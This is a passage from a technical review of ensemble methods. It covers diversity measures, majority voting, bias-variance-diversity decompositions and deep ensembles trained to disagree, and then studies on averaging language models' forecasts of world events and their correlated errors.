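On every split vote, two of the three pairs disagree. Both trios have 23 split votes, so their average disagreement is 51% (46 of 90 pairwise comparisons), more than the 48% expected from independent classifiers with the same accuracy. Both also have a double fault of 14% (13 of 90). Yet the vote is right on 57% of cases in the losing trio and 83% in the winning one.

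A split among the three classifiers helps when two are right, because they outvote the third, and hurts when only one is right, because the other two outvote it. The losing trio has more harmful splits than helpful ones, but counting splits doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Eight of the ten measures have identical values for the two trios. The losing trio is slightly more diverse by Yule's Q statistic, the measure that Kuncheva and Whitaker tentatively recommend.

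Enough disagreement guarantees that voting won't reduce accuracy. For three classifiers that are each 60% accurate on 30 cases, the vote is never less accurate than the individual classifiers once their average disagreement reaches 53%. Kuncheva and Whitaker found a threshold like this for every measure they tested. But independent classifiers fall short of it, and real classifiers usually share more mistakes than independent ones.

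### How well the measures tracked the gain

Kuncheva and Whitaker compared the measures with the vote's gain over the best member in three increasingly realistic experiments. They used rank correlation, which is 1 or −1 if a measure sorts the teams perfectly by gain and 0 if it has no relation to gain. The table gives absolute values because some measures fall as diversity rises.

| Experiment | Teams | Correlation with gain over best member |
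|---|---|---|
| Simulated votes, with similar accuracy for all members and similar dependence between all pairs | Up to 315 in each of six settings | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Every possible pattern of votes by three classifiers, each right on 18 of 30 cases | 563 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Breast-cancer diagnosis, with a different set of measurements for each of three classifiers | 14,700 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

The measures work very well when the members differ in only one way. They do worse when some pairs are more alike than others, and they have little predictive value for real classifiers of unequal accuracy. Kuncheva and Whitaker note that the gains and losses in the breast-cancer experiment were small, which makes them harder to predict, but they expect similarly small changes in most practical problems.

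Two of the breast-cancer correlations have the wrong sign. Teams with more double faults gained slightly more over their best member, probably because weak teams have more errors to correct. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures on two data sets and found that only double fault and a measure of how unevenly the errors fall across cases correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of the majority vote. This didn't surprise them, since both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy. Double fault therefore identifies accurate teams better than it identifies teams that gain from voting.

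In a fourth experiment, with nine classifiers per team and two data sets, the average correlation between diversity and the teams' accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that it is reasonable to want diverse classifiers, but that nobody had found a way of measuring diversity that helps build better teams.

*A Diversity-optimized Deep Ensemble Approach for Accurate Plant Leaf Disease Detection* (2025) proposes a new diversity measure and compares it with existing ones for ranking teams of image classifiers. The best team was right on about 99.8% of images, compared with 99.15% for the best single model. The three best teams were among those the new measure ranked highest, while none of the top ten teams by disagreement or two related measures exceeded 99.5%. These results come from one task on which nearly every model is almost perfect, so the new measure may not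 do as well elsewhere.

### Which losses allow a diversity term that ignores the outcome

A loss is a score for which lower is better. For squared error, the gain over the average member depends only on the forecasts. Wood and colleagues asked for which other losses this is true, and connected the answer to the standard account of why models make errors. *Bias* is the loss that remains when a model's forecasts are averaged over many possible training sets, and *variance* is how much the forecasts change from one training set to another. For many losses, they prove that

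$$\text{expected loss}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}$$

The diversity term is the members' average loss when the combined forecast takes the place of the outcome.

The result holds for Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error, the log loss and a common loss for counts. Each member of the family comes from a convex function $\varphi$, a curve that bends upwards:

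$$B(y,q)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(q)-\varphi'(q)\,(y-q)$$

This is the height of the curve at the outcome $y$ above the tangent line at the forecast $q$. If $\varphi(q)=q^2$, this height is the squared error.

The outcome appears in two terms of the loss: $\varphi(y)$, which is the same for every forecast, and $\varphi'(q)\,y$, the slope at the forecast multiplied by the outcome. If the slope at the combined forecast equals the average of the members' slopes, both terms cancel when we subtract the combined loss from the members' average loss, and the difference depends only on the forecasts. For squared error, the slope is $2q$, so the combined forecast has to be the ordinary average. For the log loss, the slope is the logarithm of the odds, which gives the geometric average. Neyman and Roughgarden found the same pairs of scores and averages.

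Wood and colleagues left open which losses have a bias–variance decomposition of this kind. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) proves that, apart from minor variations, only Bregman divergences do, and absolute error isn't one.

Wood and colleagues prove that for the error rate, the gain over the average member depends on the outcome under any combining rule. If three classifiers answer yes, yes and no, their majority vote is yes. If yes is right, the members' average error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0, a gain of 1/3. If no is right, the average is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1, a loss of 1/3. The disagreement is the same in both cases, which limits any diversity measure that ignores the outcome. Such measures include the recent Vendi score, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes as an estimate of an ensemble's effective size from how similar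 its members are.

Even when the diversity term does not depend on the outcome, more diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. Wood and colleagues show this with decision trees, which classify cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained each tree on a random resample of the data. When they changed only the number of trees, diversity explained more than 99% of the variation in the ensemble's gain over its average member. When they kept ten trees and changed their depth, it explained about 59%, because depth also changes bias and variance. In a similar test on handwritten digits, small neural networks were more diverse than larger ones, but the larger ones made the better ensemble.

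### Disagreement compared with error

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, work directly with the error rate. They define the disagreement-error ratio as the members' average disagreement divided by their average error. Disagreement is the chance that two members, drawn at random with replacement, give different answers. They measure the gain from voting with the improvement rate, the proportion by which the vote's error is lower than the members' average error.

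Their theorems need a condition they call competence, because a majority vote can have a higher error than its average member. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the limit as twice the average error. A team is competent if, at every margin, the cases its majority gets right by no more than that margin are at least as common as the cases it gets wrong or ties by no more than that margin. The winning trio is competent, but the losing trio isn't, because it gets 10 cases right by two votes to one and 13 wrong by the same score.

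Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent team's vote is never worse than its average member. If there are $K$ categories, the improvement rate also lies between two limits:

$$\text{ratio}\ \ge\ \text{improvement rate}\ \ge\ \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{ratio}-\frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The upper limit holds because a vote can correct a member only on a case where the two differ. Since the vote picks the most common answer, it differs from the members no more, on average, than they differ from each other. If the members' average error is 10% and their average disagreement is 4%, voting can't reduce the error below 6%. The lower limit guarantees an improvement when the ratio is above 1 for two categories, or above 1.44 for ten.

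With two categories, both trios have a ratio of 0.85, but the improvement rate is 58% for the winning trio and −8% for the losing one. Only the competence condition distinguishes them, and checking it requires the outcomes.

Theisen and colleagues tested the theory on images, text, medical data and the toxicity of chemicals. The teams they checked were competent. The correlation between the ratio and the improvement rate was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on thyroid data. Some of this correlation may arise because both quantities are divided by the same average error. The slope also varied between types of model, which the theory doesn't explain.

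They also found that voting helps much less once each model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and that disagreement then falls below the average error. Among 25 copies of the language model BERT, each adapted to the same small language tasks, disagreement was below the average error on every task. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, are an exception because a tree stops growing when it fits the data perfectly, so it can't become much larger than that.

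### Networks trained to disagree

If diversity causes the gain from averaging, training models to disagree should increase that gain. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of three or four neural networks to classify photographs. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised differences between the networks' predictions, and they defined difference in four ways. Each ensemble averaged its networks' probabilities with equal weights.

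| Networks | Effect on accuracy of rewarding disagreement | Effect on accuracy of penalising disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Improved 73% of 86 ensembles | Harmed 56% of 82 ensembles |
| Large | Harmed 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in another 29% | No harm in 74% of 149 ensembles |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary ensemble had an accuracy of 71.5%. Accuracy fell to 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and to 70.2% with a strong one. With a small penalty for disagreement, it was 71.4%.

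Abe and colleagues explain that most predictions by large networks are confident and correct, and disagreement can only harm those predictions. Suppose four networks each give the right answer a probability of 99%. The ensemble's log score is −0.01, and its gain over the average member is zero. If training lowers one network's probability to 60%, this gain rises to 0.02, so the ensemble counts as more diverse. But the ensemble's probability for the right answer falls to 89% and its log score to −0.11. Small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so disagreement does them less harm.

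Two other findings fit this explanation. The photographs on which the reward increased disagreement were usually ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. In regression, where the answer is a number, rewarding disagreement could help even large networks, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

Networks can also differ without being less accurate, for example by having different designs. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles, each of four networks with similar accuracy. Ensembles that mixed designs usually did slightly better than ensembles of a single design whose members were equally good. But the best ensembles contained the most accurate networks, even though these made nearly identical predictions. For random forests, however, the most diverse ensemble was the best.

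Later theory supports the importance of model size. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study simplified networks with more parameters than they need to fit their data. They prove that an infinite ensemble of these networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network, and that finite ensembles quickly approach a single network with the same total number of parameters. That larger network may not be among the candidates.

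### Gains over the best member

Yao and colleagues complained in 2021 that rigorous theory was lacking. Since then, an exact theory has appeared for how much an ensemble gains over its average member. It covers a wide family of losses, but the forecasts must be averaged in the way that matches the loss, which for the log score isn't the linear pool.

Less of the theory applies when the vote is compared with the best member instead of the average. Theisen and colleagues' upper limit on the gain still holds, because the best member's error can't exceed the average. If classifiers disagree much less often than they err, voting can't gain much over the best one. The lower limit doesn't hold. Suppose three independent classifiers have error rates of 2%, 20% and 20% on a problem with two categories. The ratio of disagreement to average error is 1.18, so the theorem guarantees an improvement over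 the average error of 14%. The vote's error is 4.6%, which is far better than 14% but more than twice the best member's.

For equally accurate members, where the two gains coincide, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a limit on voting with an unlimited number of models. If each model is right with probability $\alpha$, and the hidden scores that determine their errors follow normal distributions with a correlation of $\rho$, the vote's error falls to

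$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Models with an error of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 can't get below 12% by voting, however many there are.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested unequal members directly, using language models that answer questions. (This Kim did not work with Theisen.) Kim formed every possible trio from 20 to 30 models and counted the majority as right when at least two were right. The last two columns show the correlation between disagreement and the gain over the best member, before and after adjusting for the accuracy of the best and average members.

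| Question set | Trios | Trios that beat their best member | Correlation before adjusting | Correlation after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 4,060 | 9.95% | −0.69 | 0.29 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1,540 | 4.68% | −0.62 | 0.25 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions about documents) | 1,140 | 0.61% | −0.59 | −0.13 |

In every trio, some member was right on at least one question that the best member got wrong. But the other two outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Voting does a little better if the best member is chosen on half of the questions and the vote is tested on the other half. The vote then beats that member in 16%, 13% and 3% of trios.

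Before adjustment, trios that disagreed more gained less, because weak models disagree more with other models. One measure, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, was almost the same as average error, with a correlation of at least 0.97 in all three sets. After adjustment, disagreement had a modest positive relationship with the gain in two of the three sets.

Kim also gives an exact formula for the gain of a trio over its best member:

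$$G=1-B-3D+2F$$

$B$ is the best member's accuracy, $D$ is the average double fault and $F$ is the share of questions that all three members get wrong. The losing and winning trios have the same $B$ and $D$, so the whole difference between their gains comes from $F$, which is 0 for the losing trio and 4/30 for the winning one. For a given average double fault, majority voting is more accurate when the shared errors fall on a few questions that all three members get wrong than when they are spread over many questions that only two get wrong.

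A larger ensemble isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Giving weaker models equal votes probably contributed too.

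Kim's trios also vote with equal weights, so these results don't rule out a gain from stacking, which can give most of the weight to the best model. The results do show that the diversity measures add little to a record of past accuracy. In an exploratory test on new questions, adding the measures modestly improved predictions of the gain from voting when those predictions used only the trio's best and average accuracy. When the predictions used the accuracy of all three members, none of the measures improved them materially.

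## Language models forecasting world events

Kim's trios voted on questions that already had answers, but language models can also estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet. Forecasters average these probabilities like any others. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), twelve models forecast the answers to 31 questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. Douven (2026) reports in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the median of the models' forecasts was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people.

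Every forecast takes time and money, so a forecaster can collect only a limited number per question. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* which models should supply those forecasts.

### Choosing five forecasts

The test used 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, all resolved between May and July 2025. One was whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum before July. Aitchison and colleagues, of the forecasting company Mantic, gathered information on each question in advance and stored it in a fixed prompt. They tested four general-purpose models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on other forecasting questions. Each model forecast each question three times.

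Metaculus's baseline score is a rescaled log score. If $p$ is the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, the score is

$$100\,(1+\log_2 p)$$

A forecast of 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 100, and one point is about 0.007 nats. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, an earlier account of the same work, attributes gpt-oss-120b's rise from 38.6 to 45.8 to the extra training. The higher score was slightly better than that of Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of such questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scored 22.3.

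Aitchison and colleagues then scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts from the five models, with at most three from any one model. For each member of the best team, they found the best team that excluded it and measured the drop in score.

| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
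| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best team was chosen and scored on the same 113 questions, so some of its lead is probably luck. There are no confidence intervals to show how much. The trained model may also have had an unfair advantage, because its training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test period. None of them was a test question, but the outcomes of related events could have given it hints.

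The search also can't show that a mixed team beats five forecasts from one model, because the limit of three excluded single-model teams. The paper's formula uses the average of each member's three forecasts, whatever that member's share of the team, so the best team's score is based on twelve forecasts per question, not five.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much averaging repeated runs of their system improved its forecasts. On one set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. By the ambiguity decomposition, ten runs give nine tenths of the gain from unlimited runs, so further runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. Using a fixed formula to push the averaged forecasts away from 50% helped more, lowering the score to 0.1076.

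Aitchison and colleagues' experiments with continuous weights suggest how much mixing models adds, since each single model's score already averages three runs. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Shifting weight to the trained model gained about 2.7 points, or 0.019 nats. The best mix of the three gave the trained model 56% of the weight.

### Why Grok 4 was hard to replace

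Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own, but all five models scored within a few points of one another. Including any of them therefore did little to lower the group's average individual accuracy, and the benefit of adding a model depended on whether its forecasts duplicated the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. No other general model made forecasts like Grok 4's.

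The authors describe the leading models' forecasts as highly correlated, but they chart the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two forecasts from their midpoint. For the rain forecasts of 80% and 40% it is 0.086 nats. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro on this measure, while Grok 4 and the trained model were further away.

A forecaster could calculate the divergence before the outcomes are known. It was a useful guide here because the models were about equally accurate, so a model's distance from the others didn't simply reflect worse forecasts.

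The paper's appendix uses Wood and colleagues' theory to explain the gain. The theory doesn't apply exactly, because Aitchison and colleagues averaged the probabilities arithmetically, not geometrically.

### Agreement and shared errors

Two models' forecasts can be correlated because both are usually right, even if they make different mistakes. Suppose four models, E to H, answer six questions.

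| Question | Outcome | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| 5 | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) |

E and F agree on four of six questions, as do G and H, and the correlation between the forecasts is 0.5 in both pairs. But E and F never make the same mistake, so the correlation between their errors, by Bates and Granger's measure, is 0. For G and H it is 0.67. Agreement alone could not distinguish the two pairs before the outcomes were known.

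If "yes" counts as 100% and "no" as 0%, averaging lowers the Brier score by 0.083 in both pairs, because the models in each pair disagree equally often. That halves the score of E and F, from 0.167 to 0.083. It lowers the score of G and H by only a sixth, from 0.5 to 0.417, because averaging can't correct the two mistakes they share.

### How much error language models share

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro concludes that they work as "a single oracle with noise" rather than as three independent sources.

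That seems too strong. Some of the correlation comes from surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen, as Elliott describes for economic forecasts. If two models both forecast 50% on every question, their errors have a correlation of 1 even if 50% is always the true chance. Spiro's figures also suggest that averaging could help. The three models' Brier scores are 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, and together with the biases and correlations they imply that the equal-weight average would score about 0.150. That is 7% better than the score of Claude, the best of the three, although the answers to some of the questions had leaked.

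*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys might explain some of this, since good models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. This measure is useless for yes/no questions because two wrong answers are always the same.

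Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the share of questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses this share to limit the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, pairwise correlation understated the share by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Probability forecasts have a similar limit, since a linear pool's log score on a question can't be higher than its best member's.

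### Averages that gained little

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal et al., 2026) tested seven models' forecasts of all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, made before the matches were played. The models' probabilities for a win, draw or loss had an average correlation of 0.943 and an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0044, about a twentieth of the rain models'. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and the equal-weight average of their forecasts scored only 0.0047 better than the average model. That would put it at about 0.519, behind the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Letting the models search the web improved their scores by 0.023, about five times as much as averaging.

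Anyone could have used the rule of thumb to calculate that small gain from the forecasts before kickoff. Picking Gemini beforehand would have been harder, since no difference between any two models was statistically significant.

Averaging also failed to help in *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), which tested four models from different companies on 144 resolved questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The models read identical search results, recorded while the questions were still open. The average of their forecasts was no better than the best single model, which had a Brier score of 0.217. The market price scored 0.176, and even a blend weighted towards the market was worse than the market alone.

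The likely reason is that the models had the same evidence. Tao and colleagues examined the forecasts that trailed the market most and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. Averaging can't supply a fact that none of the models saw. Giving one model results from a different search service changed its score by up to 0.043, while the four models reading the same results differed by at most 0.027. Mixing search services might therefore add more diversity than mixing models, though Tao and colleagues didn't test this.

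Blending a system's forecasts with a market's sometimes beats both. On 1,610 questions from an active prediction market, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), but a blend with a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. On the ForecastBench market questions, the system scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the blend 0.079, so the blend was worse than the system alone.

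### What a forecaster could use in advance

Aitchison and colleagues and Schröder and colleagues measured differences between forecasts, which can be calculated before the outcomes are known, while Spiro and Kim and colleagues measured shared errors, which can't. Past errors can still help in choosing which models to average if the same models keep sharing errors on new questions. Testing that requires choosing models or weights on one set of questions and scoring them on another.

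Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with ForecastBench in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups and asked whether a weighted combination of two weaker models could match the strongest model in their group. They learned the weights for each pair on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

| Result for 1,121 pairs | Equal weights | Learned weights |
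|---|---|---|
| At least as good as both members | 66% | 96% |
| At least as good as the group's strongest model | 6% | 28% |

Averaging two models' forecasts with equal weights usually matched or beat the better model, whereas Kim's voting trios seldom did as well as their best member. This may be partly because averaged probabilities keep information about confidence that a vote discards. Learned weights did much better than equal weights, partly because they didn't have to sum to one and so could also correct forecasts that were too high overall. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model did not consistently improve the results.

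In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. But Peng and colleagues identified both the strongest model and the successful pairs from the test scores, so a forecaster couldn't have known in advance which pair to use. They also split the questions at random rather than by date, so related questions could fall on both sides of the split. They didn't test whether the successful pairs were the ones that disagreed most.

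In Douven's study, fifteen models without web access forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold. Douven split the questions by date, learning weights on 160 that resolved before September 2025 and testing them on 94 that resolved later.

| Forecast | Brier score on later questions |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Equal weights | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

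Both learned methods beat every individual model. Douven attributes this to diversity, meaning weakly correlated errors rather than spread between forecasts. The size of a model's weight in the logistic regression had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost none with its accuracy. With only 15 models, this correlation could easily be chance, and Douven measured it on the test questions after the outcomes were known.

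A simpler explanation is that the models were badly overconfident. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, better than everything in the table except the logistic regression. Douven also found a formula that scores 0.243 using only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. It converts the difference between their probabilities into a forecast that always stays between 27% and 73%. Much of the gain from learned weights therefore probably came from pulling extreme forecasts towards 50%.
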